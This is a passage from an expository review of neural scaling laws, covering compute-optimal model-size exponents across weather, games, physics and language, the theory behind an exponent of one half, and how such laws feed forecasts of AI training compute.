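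Forecast length makes a bigger difference. Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026), in *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, kept Subramanian and colleagues' architecture and training design, but measured the error of forecasts up to 240 hours ahead on weather from 2018 to 2022. At six hours, the pooled error followed a power law in compute almost perfectly. As the forecasts got longer, the exponent moved steadily towards zero, so extra compute reduced the error less.

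One reason may be that weather is chaotic, and small errors at the start grow until no single forecast can be right. If the error has a part $E_\infty$ that compute cannot remove and a part R that falls as $C^{-\gamma}$, then the slope of a straight-line fit is about

$$-\gamma\,\frac{R}{E_\infty + R}$$

When half of the error is irreducible, the error curve on a log-log plot is half as steep, even though the reducible part scales as before. Kiefer and colleagues fitted power laws without a term for irreducible error, so one cannot tell from their exponents whether the irreducible error or the scaling of the reducible part changed.

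Some individual variables also departed from the scaling laws, which the pooled fit did not show. For forecasts beyond about 180 hours, the error in north-south wind near the ground no longer followed a power law in the amount of data. Upper-level humidity and some geopotential levels departed from the compute law at long range. Over the course of a forecast, error grows fastest on the first day for most variables, but for geopotential the growth speeds up for several days before it slows.

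Kiefer and colleagues report how steeply error falls with compute at each forecast length, but not whether the best model size depends on forecast length. In NetHack and in diffusion models, the best size depended on how quality was measured. Choosing a model size for seven-day forecasts would require isoFLOP profiles based on seven-day errors. Cooldowns would make these profiles practical, because the part of training that uses the most compute is the same for every forecast length.

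## Whether the exponent is one half everywhere

In 2023, Hilton and colleagues conjectured that, with good hyperparameters and enough repeated runs, the best model size would grow as roughly $C^{0.5}$ in every domain. Their own exponents ran from 0.40 to 0.80, and they called their evidence inconclusive. The fitted exponents depended mainly on whether the environment was a Procgen game, Dota 2 or the digit task, and they attributed this to the many experimental details shared within each group. If those details produced the differences, the tasks themselves may have the same exponent, which would favour the conjecture.

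The allocation exponent $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ equals one half exactly when $\alpha = \beta$. The conjecture therefore means that loss falls equally fast with model size and with training data on every task, provided training cost is proportional to both.

### The argument from resolution

Hilton and colleagues pointed to a theory in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) that gives a reason for equal exponents. The theory assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface with a small number of dimensions, d. For example, a photograph contains thousands of numbers, but photographs of one object in different light and from different angles vary in only a few ways.

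The next premise is that the right answer changes smoothly along the surface, and that the model fits all its training examples and is smooth between them. Its error on a new example then depends on the distance to the nearest training example. With D examples scattered over the surface, that distance shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many examples. If the model joins neighbouring examples with nearly straight lines, its error grows as the square of the distance and a squared-error loss as the fourth power, which gives

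$$L \propto D^{-4/d}$$

For model size, the theory assumes unlimited data and a model that can use N parameters to cover the surface with about N regions. Such a model does at least as well as one that interpolates between N chosen examples, so the loss falls as $N^{-4/d}$. Both exponents are then 4/d, so an exponent of one third corresponds to a 12-dimensional surface.

Bahri and colleagues prove only a limit on how slowly the loss can fall. They expect, but do not prove, that the loss of typical networks falls at about the rate above. They tested this by training networks to imitate another network with d inputs, which let them choose d, and both exponents came out close to 4/d. On standard image datasets, the link between the exponent and the estimated dimension was less clear.

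They also analysed a linear model, which learns only the weights on a fixed set of features. If the strength of the features falls off as a power law, N parameters are enough to represent roughly the N strongest features, and D examples are enough to learn roughly the D strongest. The remaining loss has the same form in both cases. Swapping randomly chosen features for randomly chosen examples turns one formula into the other, which they call a duality.

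The equality holds only while the quantity being varied is what limits performance. When a model is far larger than its data can use, enlarging it only averages away random variation, and that part of the loss falls with exponent 1 in the network's width, whatever the data. Extra data for a model that is far too small also has an exponent of 1. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that both kinds of exponent are present at any point, since the quantity that is the bottleneck has the exponent that depends on the task, while the other has an exponent of 1. An experiment whose models were all too small for their data could therefore measure β near 1. With α at one third, it would give an allocation exponent of 0.75, an error caused by the choice of runs.

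### Steps are not examples

The most problematic premise is that the model fits its training examples completely. In the linear model, Bahri and colleagues train to the best possible solution, however many steps that takes. Training steps use up the compute budget, and compute-optimal training usually makes one pass over the data and stops well short of that solution.

In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan included training steps in the theory and found different exponents for model size and training time. A simplified version of their calculation shows why the exponents differ. Suppose that feature k has strength $k^{-b}$ in the inputs and adds $k^{-(1+s)}$ to the loss until the model learns it. A linear model with N parameters can learn roughly the first N features, a limit that *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024)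 derives for features of this kind. The remaining loss is the sum of the contributions from all later features, which is proportional to $N^{-s}$.

Gradient descent learns each feature at a speed proportional to its strength. After t steps it has learned those for which $k^{-b}t$ is greater than 1, which are the first $t^{1/b}$, and the remaining loss is proportional to $t^{-s/b}$. So α = s and β = s/b, and

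$$a = \frac{s/b}{s + s/b} = \frac{1}{1+b}$$

The exponent does not depend on the difficulty of the target, s, which cancels. The decay rate b must be greater than 1, because otherwise the strengths would add up to infinity, so the exponent is always below one half. It is 0.40 for b = 1.5 and 0.33 for b = 2. Because the exponent is below one half, training time should grow faster than model size.

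Bahri and colleagues' linear model has the same features but gives one half. The two results differ only in whether they pair model size with the number of examples, as Bahri and colleagues do, or with the number of training steps. Gradient descent needs about $D^b$ steps to learn D features from D examples, so the calculation that counts steps is the relevant one for dividing a compute budget.

Real networks, however, are nonlinear and change their features as they train. According to *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, changing features speeds up learning on hard targets and can nearly double the exponent for training time. If that exponent doubled and the one for size stayed the same, the allocation exponent would be 2/(2 + b), or 0.57 for b = 1.5. Under the same theory, the allocation exponent can be above or below one half, depending on the difficulty of the task.

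*4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette et al., 2024) analyses a linear model trained in one pass, including the noise from learning on a few examples at a time, and finds an exponent of one half in many cases but not all. The best model size depends on how complex the data and the target are, and the combinations fall into several phases. In one phase, the limited size of the model determines the loss, and the exponent is the 1/(1 + b) derived above. But over a large part of the range, noise from the optimiser matters more, and the best size grows as $C^{1/2}$ regardless of the complexities.

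Liu and Gore reach one half for language models by a different argument. They trace the data exponent of one third to the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. When the right answer is nearly certain, the softmax's gradients shrink, which makes loss fall as the number of steps to the power −1/3. They attribute the size exponent to two other effects. Loss falls as one over the width, because the model packs in more concepts than it has dimensions and they interfere, and as one over the depth, because the layers average out one another's errors. The parameter count $N$ is proportional to width squared times depth, so in a model of the best shape width and depth each grow as $N^{1/3}$. Loss therefore falls as $N^{-1/3}$, and the equal exponents for data and size give one half.

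On this account, α and β are equal because two unrelated mechanisms happen to give the same number, so they can easily differ. If only the width is enlarged, it grows as $N^{1/2}$, which makes α one half and lowers the allocation exponent to 0.40. If only the depth is enlarged, α is 1 and the exponent is 0.25. There is no clear reason for β to be one third in tasks whose outputs are not probabilities, such as predicting temperatures or forces. Liu and Gore also think that data-dependent theories may describe early training, before the model's predictions become confident.

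The force-prediction results are hard for all of these theories to explain. Across Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's four designs, α ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, but β was close to α in each. The resolution argument can accommodate this if d is the dimension of the surface on which a trained network represents the data, which is how Bahri and colleagues interpret it. For the same molecules, the most accurate design's surface would then need between a third and a half as many dimensions as the plain design's. Nobody has measured whether it does.

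### The measured exponents

The table covers studies whose tuning and use of data are clear enough to compare. The exponent is the one for model size.

| Domain | Study | Exponent | Measure of size | Settings tuned for each budget? | Data repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.46 to 0.50 | Parameters | Length of schedule only | No |
| Jets | *Carpe Datum*, 2026 | 0.10 | Parameters | No | At the largest budgets |
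| Jets | *How to scale your HEP ML models*, 2026 | 0.49 to 0.55 | Parameters | Yes, by fitted rules | No |
| Games | Hilton and colleagues, 2023 | 0.40 to 0.80 | Parameters | No | In some environments |
| Games | Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | 0.43 and 0.44 | FLOPs per frame | Yes, by fitted rules | No |
| Image generation | Chickering and colleagues, 2026 | 0.47 | Parameters | Rescaled with model size | Up to four passes |
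| Image generation | Ge and colleagues, 2026 | 0.48 to 0.52 | Activated parameters | Rescaled with model size | No |
| Interatomic forces | Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025 | 0.48 to 0.53 | Parameters | Rescaled with model size | No |
| Weather | Subramanian and colleagues, 2026 | 0.58 | Parameters | Learning rate set by model size | Yes |

Where researchers matched the settings to the budget or rescaled them with the model by a tested rule, the exponents lie between 0.43 and 0.55. The other exponents range from 0.10 to 0.80. Jets are the best single case for the conjecture, since their exponent rose from 0.10 to about one half in a study with tuned runs and more data. The exponent for language had similarly moved to about one half from 0.73. Tuning would probably lower the driving models' exponent of 0.63 too.

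Reinforcement learning is harder to reconcile with an exponent of one half everywhere. If careless tuning were the only cause of the departures, careful tuning should have brought StarPilot's exponent down to one half, but it fell to 0.44. The change of learning algorithm may explain some of that difference, but Craftax, a very different game, gave 0.43.

Zheng and colleagues' results at their largest isoFLOP budget do not support the conjecture either. Their law predicted a larger StarPilot model than the best one measured at that budget. Joining the fitted size at $10^{15}$ FLOPs to the measured best at $10^{18}$ gives an exponent of about 0.40, further from one half. In Craftax the prediction was almost exact, so the exponent there stays at 0.43.

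The exponent for weather models is above one half, but training on repeated data and using a learning rate that did not depend on the compute budget may have raised it.

The clearest exception comes from Brehmer and colleagues, who trained two transformers to predict the same colliding objects and found exponents of 0.29 and 0.68. These results are not in the table because the researchers tuned by hand and used one batch size. Both exponents could really be one half, but the measurement errors would then have to be large and in opposite directions.

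### What a flat optimum does to the error bars

The flat optimum lets small, drifting errors in the estimated best size distort the exponent, as in the earlier example with Chinchilla's budgets. The general rule is simple. Suppose that the estimate is too small by a factor e at the lowest budget and too large by the same factor at the highest, with a steady drift in between. If the highest budget is R times the lowest, the exponent comes out too high by

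$$\Delta a = \frac{2\ln e}{\ln R}$$

The weather budgets span a factor of 1,000. Over that range, a true exponent of 0.50 would appear as 0.584 if the estimated best model size were about 1.34 times too small at the smallest budget and 1.34 times too large at the largest. With size and data exponents of 0.35, a model 1.34 times too large has only about 0.5% more reducible loss than the best one. The estimates at the upper end may be less reliable, because a parabola explained only 88% and 84% of the variation in loss at the two largest budgets, compared with at least 95% at each of the eight smaller ones.

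For Craftax, the range is also a factor of 1,000 with the largest isoFLOP budget included, and an error of a factor of 1.27 at each end would change the exponent from 0.50 to 0.43. The ratings are noisy enough to hide errors of that size. In StarPilot, a 31% error in size lowered the rating by only eight points, but in Craftax a network within 3% of the best size rated 25 points below the best. Such a small difference in size is very unlikely to have caused the 25-point gap, which suggests that noise between runs matters more than a moderate error in size.

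More runs reduce random errors but not drift in the measured optimum. If the optimum could drift by a factor of 1.3 in each direction, keeping the exponent within 0.02 would require budgets spanning more than eleven orders of magnitude. No study outside language covers a range close to that. The usual error bars describe only the scatter around a fitted line, which is why the jet study's three methods could give exponents that differed by 0.06 with error bars of 0.01 to 0.03.

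These measurements therefore cannot show that the exponent is exactly one half anywhere, and they do not rule it out for weather. The evidence for a different exponent is stronger in reinforcement learning, because two games deviate in the same direction and a held-out budget did not correct either deviation. Even there, the practical difference is modest. A laboratory that used 0.50 when the true exponent was 0.43 would build a model 1.6 times too large after a thousandfold increase in compute. If the arithmetic for language models applies, about 8% more compute would make up the loss.

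### Why the coefficients differ so much

An exponent of one half everywhere would still leave the best model size unknown. When α and β are equal, the derivation gives

$$N^* = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{\frac{1}{2\alpha}}\left(\frac{C}{k}\right)^{\frac12}, \qquad \frac{D^*}{N^*} = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha}}$$

where A and B are the constants that multiply the size and data terms of the loss, and k is the number of FLOPs per parameter per example. Because α is small, these formulas magnify modest differences between tasks. With α at one third, a task with a tenfold larger B needs 1,000 times as many examples per parameter, and its best model is 32 times smaller at the same budget. The driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models with equal compute, and a difference of about 14-fold in B/A would be enough to explain that. With α near 0.8, as in the steepest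 force-prediction design, a tenfold difference in B would make the best model only about four times smaller.

B is large when a model learns little from each example, as in uneventful driving or in games with long horizons. Hilton and colleagues found that the best game-playing network was consistently smaller than the best generative model for the same compute, except in the toy digit task. They name the horizon and k as possible causes of the difference.

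Zheng and colleagues' two games give a fairly controlled comparison, because they shared a laboratory, learning algorithm and tuning procedure and had nearly the same exponents. At $10^{18}$ FLOPs, the predicted best network uses 485 million FLOPs per frame for StarPilot and 27 million for Craftax, so the Craftax agent should train on 18 times as many frames. Some of the gap presumably comes from the inputs, since StarPilot agents process images with a convolutional network, while Craftax agents receive the map as symbols.

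Training choices shift the coefficients too. Liu and Gore found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters was unusually high for Pythia, a family of openly released language models, and suspect that Pythia's large, constant batch size is partly responsible. They also cite evidence that Muon, a newer optimiser, speeds up training by a constant factor and leaves the exponent about the same. In the jet study, giving the model more of the detector's information lowered the loss at every budget, but the frontiers stayed nearly parallel.

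The theories do little to predict any of this. Bahri and colleagues' duality makes parameters and examples interchangeable, which, taken literally, would put the best ratio near one. The measured ratios are about 20 tokens per parameter for text, 200 for images and 450 patches for weather. These ratios depend on what counts as one example. Counting whole jets instead of their constituents, for instance, divides the ratio by 43 without changing the best model. The best model size at a given compute budget doesn't depend on that choice, but for now researchers can find it only through training runs in the domain itself.

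## Forecasting compute needs from these laws

An allocation law starts from a compute budget and gives a model size. Forecasters often run it backwards. They start from the size of model that they think a task needs, and the law gives the compute. Solving $N^* = G(C/k)^a$ for the budget gives

$$C = k\left(\frac{N}{G}\right)^{1/a}$$

For language models, training on 20 tokens per parameter at 6 FLOPs per parameter per token takes $C = 120N^2$ FLOPs, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters then needs $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, about what Chinchilla used.

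### Starting from the brain

The best-known forecast of this kind is the 2020 "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when AI would become transformative, meaning that it would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Hilton and colleagues summarise the steps that involve scaling laws. Cotra uses the human brain to estimate how many parameters a transformative model would have, then uses an allocation law to calculate the compute needed to train a model of that size. Comparing that compute with the growth of training budgets gives a date.

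This example uses round numbers, not Cotra's own. The brain has at least $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If each counts as one parameter, training under the language law would take $2 \times 10^{15}$ tokens and $1.2 \times 10^{30}$ FLOPs, about two million times Chinchilla's training compute.

The law gives only the budget at which extra compute helps equally whether spent on parameters or on data. The idea that a model of this size could do a person's work comes entirely from the analogy with the brain.

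The analogy also accounts for the brain's size but not its speed of learning. Hilton and colleagues crudely estimate that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of Dota 2 to match an infinitely wide network trained on 5 billion steps, which makes the person 100 to 1,000 times more efficient with experience. Their networks learned from scratch, and the researchers expect a smaller gap for models pretrained on other data. A scaling law measured on agents trained from scratch may therefore overstate the compute a pretrained model would need.

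Cotra's own view moved towards earlier dates. In 2022 she brought her median estimate for transformative AI forward from about 2050 to about 2040.

### Adding the horizon

A language model gets feedback on every token, but feedback on a week's work may take a week to arrive. Cotra accounted for this with an "effective horizon length", defined so that the training data needed is proportional to it. It depends on how delayed, rare and noisy the rewards are. If a task's effective horizon is 1,000 times longer, a model of the same size needs 1,000 times as much data, and the brain-sized example needs $1.2 \times 10^{33}$ FLOPs.

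Hilton and colleagues say that their digit task "validates and refines" this analysis. Part of the data requirement does not depend on delay, which matters a great deal for a forecast. In their fitted laws, a 256-fold longer horizon raised the compute for one network size only about fourfold, so assuming proportionality would have overestimated the compute by a factor of 64. If compute kept rising along the straight line through those two results, the fixed part would still make up a tenth of the total at a horizon of about 750.

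Their experiment varied only the delay. They note that rare or noisy rewards could change the exponent as well as the coefficient if the rarity or noise changes during training.

### How far the answer moves

Making the model 1,000 times larger multiplies the compute by $1000^{1/a}$. The exponents that researchers have measured give very different results:

| Exponent | Where researchers measured it | Compute multiplied by | Data multiplied by |
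|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | FruitBot, easy version | 32 million | 32,000 |
| 0.43 | Craftax | 9.5 million | 9,500 |
| 0.50 | Text, after tuning | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 0.58 | Weather | 150,000 | 150 |
| 0.73 | Text, in 2020 | 13,000 | 13 |
| 0.80 | Naming digits, highest value | 5,600 | 5.6 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 5,000. Even the replication of the Chinchilla fit, which has an exponent of 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, gives a 2.6-fold range in compute at plus or minus one standard error. Hilton and colleagues warn that the biological anchors framework is particularly sensitive to the exponent because it extrapolates so far.

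The same error in the exponent does much less damage when a laboratory uses the law to choose a model size for a given compute budget, because loss changes little near the best size. Using 0.55 when the true value is 0.50 wastes only about 4% of the compute after a thousandfold increase in budget. When a forecaster instead uses the law to estimate the compute for a fixed model size, the whole error goes into the estimate, so the same mistake makes it 3.5 times too low for a model 1,000 times larger.

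The coefficient adds a separate uncertainty. The coefficients for Dota 2 and the digit task differ so much that a forecaster who used the one from the wrong task could be off by a factor of 2,000 at every model size. For the brain-sized model, the two coefficients give forecasts of $1.2 \times 10^{30}$ and $2.4 \times 10^{33}$ FLOPs.

If the budget for the largest training runs grows tenfold every two years, a 2,000-fold error in the coefficient shifts the forecast date by 6.6 years. For a thousandfold larger model, the forecast dates from exponents of 0.40 and 0.80 differ by 7.5 years. If both errors are in the same direction, the date moves by about 14 years.

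### The record so far

Forecasts of the best model size have done well. Chinchilla, whose size came from such a forecast, clearly beat Gopher. In reinforcement learning, the sizes that Zheng and colleagues predicted for ten times the compute used in their fit were at most 31% too large. The main failure was the exponent of 0.73 for text, which came from flawed measurements at small scale.

However, developers often choose a different size on purpose. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), the leading models are up to 100 times "overtrained" by the Chinchilla standard, which keeps them cheap to run in reinforcement learning and in use. A model trained at 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters is ten times smaller than the compute-optimal model for its budget. By the earlier arithmetic for language models, a compute-optimal model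 could reach the same loss with about a fifth of the compute. Estimating the overtrained model's budget from its parameter count with $C = 120N^2$ would give a figure 100 times too low.

Forecasts of performance at larger compute budgets have a mixed record. They have worked well for the loss of language models. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a talk by that model's developers at OpenAI, reports that they regard predictable test loss as a defining feature of the GPT series. Outside language, Elo ratings at 100 times the fitted compute fell about 80 points short of the forecast, and the larger weather model, which had to repeat a fixed dataset, had nearly twice the loss its law predicted.

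There is little evidence on how accurately anyone can forecast the compute a new task will need. Jones predicted results on larger Hex boards from smaller ones, but the boards differ only in size, and perfect play gave a fixed target. The forecasts for reaching human scores in NetHack extrapolated to about five million times the largest compute budget in the experiment. Intrinsic performance cannot help here because it is undefined for a score that no agent has reached. The brain-based forecast is even harder to check, since nobody knows which measurable score would correspond to a transformative model.

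### Laws for a fixed recipe

The main objection to all such forecasts is that a scaling law holds only for one training method and one kind of data. In a 2021 critique of the biological anchors report, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the compute needed for human-level AI depends on what researchers know about building it, so figures from the brain are of little use for estimating that compute. Cotra's framework allows for better methods by estimating the compute needed with 2020 algorithms and lowering that figure each year. The forecast therefore also depends on how fast methods improve, which an allocation law cannot predict.

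To measure how much the recipe had changed, Patel and Han took a representative published model design and training set-up, and a representative public dataset, from each of several years between 2019 and 2025. They trained models using combinations of these with up to $10^{19}$ FLOPs. Because the datasets differed, they compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At $10^{19}$ FLOPs, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training set-ups reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

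The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, and adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the factors multiply, the 2025 recipe needed about 44 times less compute than the 2019 one. A forecaster who measured the 2019 law correctly and assumed nothing would change would have overestimated the compute needed in 2025 by the same factor.

These were small models, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large ones, which can absorb more low-quality text. They also think that the factor of 3.7 understates the value of better model designs, which mainly helped by making very large training runs possible. If so, a law from 2019 could predict a loss for a compute budget at which training with the 2019 recipe would have failed.

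Better methods may also change the slope of a law. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes innovations that help little or even hurt in small training runs but help more as compute grows. In one example with invented numbers, a method acts like 1.1 times the compute at $10^{20}$ FLOPs and like 4 times at $10^{25}$. If the gain grew steadily between those points, effective compute would grow as about $C^{1.11}$, and a loss exponent of 0.175 would become about 0.195. A laboratory that tested the method only at the small scale would see a 10% gain in effective compute and might discard it. Steeper laws have been measured in force prediction, where the richer equivariant designs pulled further ahead of the plain one as the budget grew.

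### A sudden change in OpenAI's losses

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, before developers train it further with reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use pretraining loss to compare progress and set shared safety standards. OpenAI measured the losses on its own code, which the GPT-4.5 team had valued as a test because it was not public, so the models could not have memorised it.

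*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out one internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

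A standard scaling law instead predicts that if compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss shrinks by a constant percentage, so it falls by less each year. If the exponent stayed the same and compute had been growing fourfold a year, making the loss fall seven times as fast from the same level would require compute to grow by a factor of $4^7$, or about 16,000, a year. An explanation for a sevenfold speed-up must therefore involve a better training recipe, unusually slow growth in compute beforehand, or a fault in the measurement.

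There is some evidence for slow growth. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then caught up within a few months by applying two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity. On this reading, the earlier period was the unusual one. If pretraining compute had grown by only 30% a year, a sevenfold faster fall would need roughly sixfold annual growth, which is far easier to believe. gw treats this as the default explanation and does not claim to have established it.

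The published losses fit that account. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the larger GPT-4.5 had a lower loss.

Mowshowitz also raises possible faults in the data. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. That would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the acceleration.

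The chart shows losses by date, so it cannot test a scaling law directly. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOPs. That plot would show whether the recent models lie on the old curve at much larger budgets, as gw's account partly implies, or on a lower one. Either way, extending the trend by date from 2025 would have badly underestimated progress.

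Even an accurate forecast of loss would leave out much of what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A forecast of capability would therefore need a scaling law for reinforcement learning too. The laws measured so far for that stage come mostly from games.
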